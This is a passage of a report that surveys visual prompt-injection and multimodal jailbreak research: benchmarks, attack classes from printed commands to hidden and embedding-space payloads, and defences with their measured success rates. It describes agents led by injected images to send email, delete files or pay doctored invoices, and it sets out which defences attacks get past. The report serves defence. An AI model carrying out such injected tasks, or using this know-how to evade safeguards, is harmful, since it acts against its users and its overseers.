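The researchers attribute the computer-use agents' lower attack success rates to Anthropic's training and a proprietary layer in its framework. Sonnet 3.7 was tested in both frameworks, so its results allow a more informative comparison. Pop-ups succeeded far less often in Anthropic's framework, but Messenger attacks succeeded more often, and email attacks about equally often. The malicious tasks also differed between the frameworks. The Messenger figures are particularly uncertain because the published rates imply only 13 computer-use cases and 10 browser-use cases.

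The other defence was a warning in the system prompt, which lowered some success rates, raised others and had no significant effect overall.

The benchmark can't show how much of the risk comes from images, because the malicious text is both visible on the screen and present in the page's HTML, which browser agents can read as text. The benchmark also includes no perturbed or hidden payloads.

### What do the laboratories report?

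Developers of commercial models publish their own injection tests in system cards, which are documents on a model's abilities and safety. According to The Decoder, the card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attack succeeded on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. If this is a fair sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be about 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8.

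In the July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest agent safety gains over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results do not cover the newest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), which could do better or worse.

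Results for one setting don't necessarily apply to another. VentureBeat reports that the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. In the graphical-interface test described earlier, 57.1% of attacks still succeeded by the 200th attempt with safeguards on, only about a quarter fewer than without them. Anthropic's better results for its browser extension come from tests against an attacker that combines techniques already known to work.

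In one card, Anthropic lists separate adaptive tests for coding, computer use and browser use. These categories don't show how an attack reaches the agent, since a browser agent may receive a screenshot, the page's text or both. None of the rates above separates commands in screenshots from those in page text, and none is specific to perturbed or hidden payloads. A company therefore can't use the zero rate for Opus 5 to estimate the risk from a doctored invoice.

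### Limiting tools and asking the user

Tool limits are the simplest of these safeguards, and a result from *VPI-Bench* suggests they would help most when the user's task doesn't require the tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. An agent that only summarises email doesn't need to send any, so removing its sending tool would stop the remaining attempts that depend on it without affecting the user's task. An agent that writes replies needs the tool and is also more likely to misuse it.

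The benchmark's researchers recommend that operating systems distinguish an agent's actions from the user's and require extra verification for agent actions such as deleting a file. They did not test this, but such a rule would have protected the settings files in the OpenClaw demonstration.

Confirmation makes the user the last check, so it works only if the user can see what is wrong. The software should build the confirmation request from the actual tool call, because a fooled model might describe the action incorrectly. Showing where each value came from would also help. A clerk approving a payment can't recognise a false account number by looking at it, but can ask why the number came from the invoice instead of the firm's records.

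The timing of the user's approval also matters. Foerster and colleagues point out that a fixed plan lets the user approve the whole task before it starts. But at that point the program contains only instructions such as closing the cookie notice, without the coordinates, so the user could not notice either of the researchers' branch-steering attacks. For payments, the clerk should also see the final values just before the transfer.

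### Where has anyone tested the claim?

CaMeL's protection against actions outside the plan doesn't depend on the kind of attack, because the image never reaches the planner. This follows from the design, provided the interpreter has no faults. Foerster and colleagues had to relax the design slightly in one variant, based on a system called Fides, in which the planner chooses one step at a time. They let the planner see yes-or-no answers about the screen, but limited the number of steps and how often it could reuse an answer, because enough answers could reveal everything on the screen.

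The kind of attack still matters when the attacker wants the model to report a false value. The quarantined model has to read the invoice, and it can be as vulnerable as any other VLM. Faint text might mislead one model and not another, and small pixel changes might fail unless the attacker has the model's weights. A company that uses CaMeL would still benefit from a quarantined model that resists these attacks.

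The table shows which kinds of visual injection researchers have tried against the two designs.

| Kind of injection | Fixed plan for computer use | Provenance binding |
|---|---|---|
| Typographic | A fake cookie notice steered the agent | No test of words that a VLM reads directly |
| Perturbation | An altered banner steered the agent | No test |
| Steganographic | No test | Blocked all 24 payloads after decoding |
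| Embedding-space | No test | No test |

The earlier example of an unsigned invoice that passes for a signed approval shows why the missing embedding-space test matters. If the planner's program makes payment depend on that approval, the interpreter would schedule the payment while following the plan exactly.

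## Does a defence that works on one kind of attack carry over to the others?

A supplier who fails with a printed command can try altered pixels next, so the clerk's firm wants a defence that covers several kinds of attack. To check for this, researchers have to run the same defence against several attacks on the same models. Two benchmarks do this on a fairly large scale, but both test jailbreaks, not injection.

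### MMJ-Bench: written text and optimised pixels

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks and four defences on six open VLMs, all now old, using the same 200 harmful requests for every attack. FigStep writes the request as text on a blank image, and MM-SafetyBench pairs a written keyword with a related picture. Hades combines written text, a generated picture and an optimised perturbation. The other three attacks, VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM, only optimise pixels. The benchmark therefore covers the jailbreak equivalents of typographic and perturbation injection. It includes no hidden payloads, and it lists an embedding-space attack but doesn't test it.

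The four defences work in different ways. VLGuard fine-tunes the model on examples of safe and unsafe requests, and AdaShield adds a protective prompt. JailGuard rotates the image by random amounts and flags it if the model's responses differ too much. CIDER removes noise from the image and flags it if this changes how closely the image matches the request.

The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) before and after each defence, calculated from the published rates for each model. VLGuard's starting rates differ because Weng and colleagues applied it to only four of the six models.

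| Attack | VLGuard | JailGuard | AdaShield | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 31% → 9% | 25% → 12% | 25% → 1% | Not run |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25% → 8% | 22% → 12% | 22% → 2% | Not run |
| Hades | 27% → 3% | 26% → 16% | 26% → 3% | Not run |
| VisualAdv, budget 16/255 | 33% → 3% | 37% → 24% | Not run | 37% → 4% |
| VisualAdv, budget 64/255 | 32% → 4% | 37% → 27% | Not run | 37% → 12% |
| VisualAdv, no limit | 32% → 3% | 40% → 26% | Not run | 40% → 3% |
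| ImgJP | 37% → 2% | 42% → 21% | Not run | 42% → 3% |
| AttackVLM | 35% → 1% | 38% → 20% | Not run | Not run |

AdaShield and CIDER did very well, but the researchers tested each only on the kind of attack it was designed for. Only the results for VLGuard and JailGuard help show whether protection carries over to other kinds.

VLGuard seems to carry over, since it cut the average success rate of every attack by at least 70%. However, its effect differed greatly between models. With VLGuard, none of the attacks succeeded on the two LLaVA models, while on Qwen-VL the success rate of FigStep fell only from 42% to 33%.

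There is also reason to doubt that VLGuard protected against the altered pixels. In the pixel attacks, the user typed the harmful request in plain words alongside the image. The same requests sent with a blank image succeeded 40% of the time on average, about as often as with an optimised image (37% to 42%). The altered pixels therefore seem to have added little, and VLGuard may only have taught the models to refuse the typed request.

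Some of the defences lowered models' scores on MM-Vet, a test of ordinary tasks. CIDER lowered the scores of all six models, and JailGuard cut Qwen-VL's from 49 to 25 out of 100. AdaShield cut LLaVA-1.5's from 31 to 15, although Weng and colleagues describe its effect on ordinary tasks as minimal or positive.

### OmniSafeBench-MM: different results for four attacks

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides a toolbox with 13 attacks and 15 defences, but its main defence results cover only four of the attacks, none of which optimises pixels. The four are FigStep; CS-DJ, which distracts the model with extra sub-images; MML, which encodes the request for the model to decode; and HIMRD, which splits the request between the image and the typed prompt.

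All four rely on content that the model can perceive normally, so their closest equivalent is typographic injection. Like a hidden payload, MML has to be decoded, but its encoded text is visible to anyone looking at the picture. The researchers also ran five attacks that optimise pixels, which succeeded 15% to 63% of the time, but they tested these only on an undefended MiniGPT-4.

The next table shows some of the results on GPT-4o. An attack counted as successful if the response was harmful, relevant to the request and reasonably detailed.

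| Defence | What it does | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield | Adds a protective prompt | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| JailGuard | Compares responses to altered copies | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| CIDER | Compares the image before and after denoising | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| DPS | Corrects the answer using parts of the image | 10.5% | 3.1% | 42.1% | 5.0% |
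| Llama Guard 4 | Classifies the request as safe or unsafe | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| QGuard | Classifies the request as safe or unsafe | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | Checks the response and rewrites it if harmful | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Even among these related attacks, protection often failed to carry over. JailGuard cut the attack success rate (ASR) of CS-DJ by 86% and that of MML by less than 1%, while QGuard cut the same rates by 19% and 99.8%. Averaging over the four attacks obscures this difference. JailGuard was the best of all the defences against CS-DJ, yet its average remaining ASR was 19.6%, compared with 5.6% for QGuard.

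With ShieldLM, another check on the model's responses, 56.3% of MML attacks in *OmniSafeBench-MM* still succeeded, almost as many as without it. But the paper's written summary describes attack success rates with ShieldLM as consistently low, at up to about 21%.

The benchmark also tested VLGuard and CoCa on LLaVA-1.5. CoCa adjusts the model's word choices as it writes. Both defences reduced FigStep's success rate from 15.5% to zero and HIMRD's from 20.2% to about 1% or less. But CS-DJ never succeeded on the undefended model and MML succeeded only 0.7% of the time, so the results for these two attacks can't show whether the defences helped.

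DPS cut FigStep by 68% here, but when other researchers tested it against altered pixels, it gave almost no protection in the SmoothShift comparison and did worst of five defences against CrossMPI. The models and goals differ between these tests, but together they are fairly good evidence that a defence can work on written content and fail on altered pixels.

### What do these results leave untested for injection?

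A jailbreak defence can succeed by refusing to answer. If the clerk's assistant refuses to process a doctored invoice, it prevents the payment to the supplier but also leaves the clerk without an answer. Neither benchmark measures whether an honest user's task still gets done during an attack, or whether the attack can trigger an exact tool call. Many of the defences also look for harmful requests, which an injection doesn't have to contain.

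Some guard models may not respond to the image. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as guards against jailbreaks. On average, the models detected 78% of FigStep attacks, 68% of MM-SafetyBench attacks and 43% of MML attacks. One model, MultiGuard, detected essentially all attacks of each kind, which looks like excellent protection.

But MultiGuard also flagged 84% of harmless pictures when the typed prompt resembled those used in jailbreaks. When the researchers replaced the images in unsafe requests with blank ones, it still flagged 79% of the requests. It flagged almost none of the ordinary questions about pictures, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the typed prompts. In an injection, the typed prompt is the clerk's honest question, so a guard that relies on suspicious wording in the prompt would have nothing to react to.

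There is less evidence on injection itself. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared text-based and image-based detectors for web agents. Some detectors recognised explicit instructions or visible changes to an image with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed on attacks that gave no explicit instruction or changed pixels imperceptibly. A detector that recognises printed commands therefore may not recognise perturbations.

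*BrowseSafe++* makes a cleaner but narrower comparison. It presents the same injected words in four forms (HTML, simplified text, a structured list of page elements and a screenshot), after checking that the words appear in each. This tests whether a detector depends on the form of the page. But all the injections are written text, so the benchmark can't show whether a detector would work on the other three classes of injection.

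### NutVLM: protection against every attack in driving?

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against "full-dimension" attacks on VLMs that drive cars. The term covers visible patches in one part of the image and faint changes across all of it, but not hidden payloads or signs with written instructions.

The defence first rebuilds the image in blocks and measures the error in each block. Large errors suggest an attack, and their distribution suggests which kind. One of the measures is

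C = error in the largest connected region ÷ error in the whole image

If C is high, the defence treats the image as having a patch and covers that region in grey. If the errors are spread out, it uses CLIP to compute a few extra words and adds them to the prompt to redirect the model's attention to the scene.

The main test used Dolphins, a driving model, and scored it on a combination of accuracy and language quality. Without an attack, NutVLM raised the score from 45.03 to 46.83, a gain of 1.80 points. Under attacks of four increasing strengths, the gains were between 0.19 and 1.39 points. Since the gain was largest on clean images, much of it probably does not come from undoing attacks.

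The defence did better against patches, raising an average score by 3.83, from 52.48 to 56.31. The study's headline improvement of 4.89% equals this gain plus the average gain of 1.06 against faint changes. The two gains come from different scoring methods, so their sum has no clear meaning.

Peng and colleagues also tried six other attacks, including AdvCLIP and SGA, which disturb the match between image and text vectors. These two come closest to embedding-space injection. But without a defence, the score on Dolphins was higher under both attacks (47.44 and 46.42) than on clean images (45.03), so these results can't show that a defence works against them.

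In the main comparison, JPEG compression scored below the undefended model at every level, including on clean images, where it scored 43.20. It is still the only defence with published results for all four classes, if this study's faint perturbations are counted.

### JPEG compression across the classes

JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels by the strengths of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds each strength c to a multiple of a step size q:

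c′ = q · round(c ÷ q)

Lower quality means larger rounding steps. Suppose the step size, q, is 20 and a pattern has a strength of 40. If an attacker's faint change raises it to 43, rounding returns it to 40 and the change disappears. A black letter on a white page can change some strengths by hundreds, so most of the letter survives.

Data in the lowest bits of the pixels should disappear for the same reason. Li and colleagues explain that other hiding methods avoid this by changing the rounded strengths, for example by moving one from 40 to 60. Such a change survives if the next program to save the image uses the same rounding steps, but larger steps can erase it.

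One would therefore expect JPEG to help much more against most hidden payloads than against printed words. The published figures don't show this.

| Attack and target | Class | Success means | Without JPEG | With JPEG | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-After-Me on GPT-5.5 | Typographic | Exact tool call | 47% | 21% | 55% |
| Repeat-After-Me on Opus 4.7 | Typographic | Exact tool call | 47% | 24% | 49% |
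| Repeat-After-Me on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typographic | Exact tool call | 85% | 65% | 24% |
| Pathade's hidden commands on eight VLMs | Steganographic | Signs that the model processed the command | 24.3% | 11.7% | 52% |
| Adversarial illusions on ImageBind | Embedding-space | Attacker's label | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| Jia, Qin and colleagues' attack on six commercial VLMs | Embedding-space | Description that resembles the target picture | 85.5% | 80.3% | 6% |

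The reductions for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Pathade's payloads are all close to 50%, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. It doesn't show that compression halves both printed and hidden attacks.

The strength of the compression is one reason. Chen and colleagues saved the images at "much lower quality" and Pathade used "aggressive" compression, but neither reports the setting that produced these figures. In a separate test at a quality of 85 out of 100, Pathade found that 67.3% of attacks survived, so compression reduced attacks by 33% rather than 52%. The two studies' results could have been much further apart at other settings.

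The studies also measured different things on different models. Repeat-After-Me needed an error-free tool call, so compression could defeat it by making one character hard to read. Pathade tested models several generations older and counted looser signs of influence as successes. Some of those successes may not have involved a hidden command.

Chance also affects these figures. If compression only stops attacks and never makes a failed one succeed, 21 of the 47 successful images still worked on GPT-5.5 after compression. The Wilson interval for that share gives a reduction of 41% to 69%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 16% to 34%, so the difference between the two models is probably real, and the effect of compression on printed text seems to depend heavily on the model.

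The two embedding-space results differ even more, at 95% and 6%, so an attack's class is little help in predicting how well compression will work. In five of the six rows, the attacker had also not prepared for compression. The exception is Pathade's row, where one of the three hiding methods makes some allowance for JPEG. When the attacker prepared the illusions on ImageBind for compression, few of them failed.

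### Which defences have been tested on which classes?

The table below combines the evidence from jailbreaks and injection. It uses the same labels as the earlier table of adaptive tests, with "adaptive" short for fully adaptive and "oblivious" for defence-oblivious. Where there is no test but the way the defence works gives a clear prediction, the table marks the expected success or failure.

| Defence family | Typographic | Perturbation | Steganographic | Embedding-space |
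|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring, compressing, shifting or rebuilding the image | Oblivious | Adaptive | Partly adaptive | Adaptive |
| Extracting and filtering text | Oblivious | Expected to fail | Oblivious | Expected to fail |
| Suppressing or replacing words | Oblivious | Expected to fail | Untested | Expected to fail |
| Warning prompts | Partly adaptive | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Adversarially trained encoders | Expected to fail | Adaptive | Untested | Expected to help |
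| Training or steering the model to obey only the user | Oblivious | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Comparing responses or vectors for altered copies | Oblivious, jailbreaks only | Oblivious | Untested | Partly adaptive |
| Trained detectors, including steganalysis | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious |
| Fixing the plan in advance | Partly adaptive | Partly adaptive | Expected to help | Expected to help |
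| Tracking text from decoding tools | Expected to fail | Expected to fail | Partly adaptive | Expected to fail |

These marks describe only the tests, not the results. The row for trained detectors has a test in every column, but the tests used different detectors. WARD-2B looks for malicious pop-ups, Xu-Net for hidden data, and NutVLM's detector for patches and noise. The embedding-space entry in that row is also based on NutVLM's tests, in which the attacks did little damage.

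Text extraction can't detect a perturbation because OCR software usually returns the same words from the altered invoice as from the original. If the firm gave the model only the extracted text, the altered pixels would no longer reach it. But in Liu, Xu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B followed planted commands far more often when it received them as extracted text than as images, so this change could protect the firm against perturbations while making printed commands more likely to succeed.

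Blurring has the opposite strengths. If an attack changes each pixel by 4 levels up or down at random, a filter that averages blocks of nine pixels shrinks the typical change to 4 ÷ √9, or about 1.3 levels. The same filter leaves the middle of a black letter stroke six pixels wide as dark as before. An attacker who expects the filter can use broader patterns that survive averaging, so the adaptive results deserve more weight than this calculation.

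Some defences can work against each other. The contrast stretching that reveals near-white text multiplies every difference by 17, so a perturbation of 4 levels on a white page could grow to as much as 68 levels. This is another reason not to show the assistant the stretched image.

Both predictions for adversarially trained encoders follow from their training, which includes small pixel changes that move the image's vector but does not include large printed commands.

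The largest gap is that warning prompts and methods that make the model obey only the user have been tested only against typographic injection. Both are attractive because, in theory, they don't depend on how a command got into the image. They might help if altered pixels made the model perceive a command, but probably not if the pixels only made an unsigned invoice look approved.

Of the four kinds of injection, embedding-space injection has the fewest tests, with results for three of the ten defence families. Steganographic injection has the most defence families with neither a test nor a clear prediction.

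### Attacks that combine classes

An attacker can also use several classes at once. How well separate defences then work depends on how the parts of the attack fit together. Suppose one defence leaves a printed part working with probability p₁ and another leaves a pixel part working with probability p₂. If the attack needs both parts, and the two defences act independently, it succeeds with probability

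p₁ · p₂

If either part is enough, the probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

When each defence lets through 20%, these come to 4% and 36%.

Balakrishnan and Mendapara's attack needs both text too degraded to read and pixel changes that make a model respond to that text. SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes* gives the example of a web page banner carrying a command that people can't read. An OCR filter would probably miss the command. Smoothing the image might remove the pixel changes that make the attack work, but nobody has yet reported testing this.

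*Reading Between the Pixels* found a link between vector distance and the success of written attacks. This is weak evidence that a defence that protects the encoder would also weaken printed commands, because the distance mostly reflects legibility.

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh pair a generic typed prompt with an image whose vector matches that of harmful content. A filter that checks only the prompt misses the attack, because the harmful part is in the image. The earlier example of an unsigned invoice that passes for a signed approval has the same structure, except that the clerk unknowingly supplies the generic prompt.

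Combining classes doesn't always make an attack stronger. CoTTA combines three classes, but it seldom produced an exact tool call in tests by Chen and colleagues. Promptfoo's *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, an entry in a security vendor's database, describes it as producing exact, attacker-chosen output.

The measured success rate of Hades depends on which judge scores it. With GPT-4 as judge, Hades had the highest average success rate of any attack in *MMJ-Bench*, at 54%. Under a stricter classifier, the rate was 26%, well below the rates for pixel-only attacks. VLGuard and AdaShield each reduced that 26% to about 3%. Weng and colleagues did not run CIDER, the only one of the four defences designed to find perturbations, against Hades, so it is unknown whether removing the perturbation alone would have stopped the attack.

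In the OpenClaw experiment, the agent's warnings blocked every typed attack on GPT-5.5 but few attacks that added an image. This is the clearest measured case of a defence that stopped one part of an attack but failed against the combination. Chen and colleagues did not report results for the image alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack needed both the text and the image.
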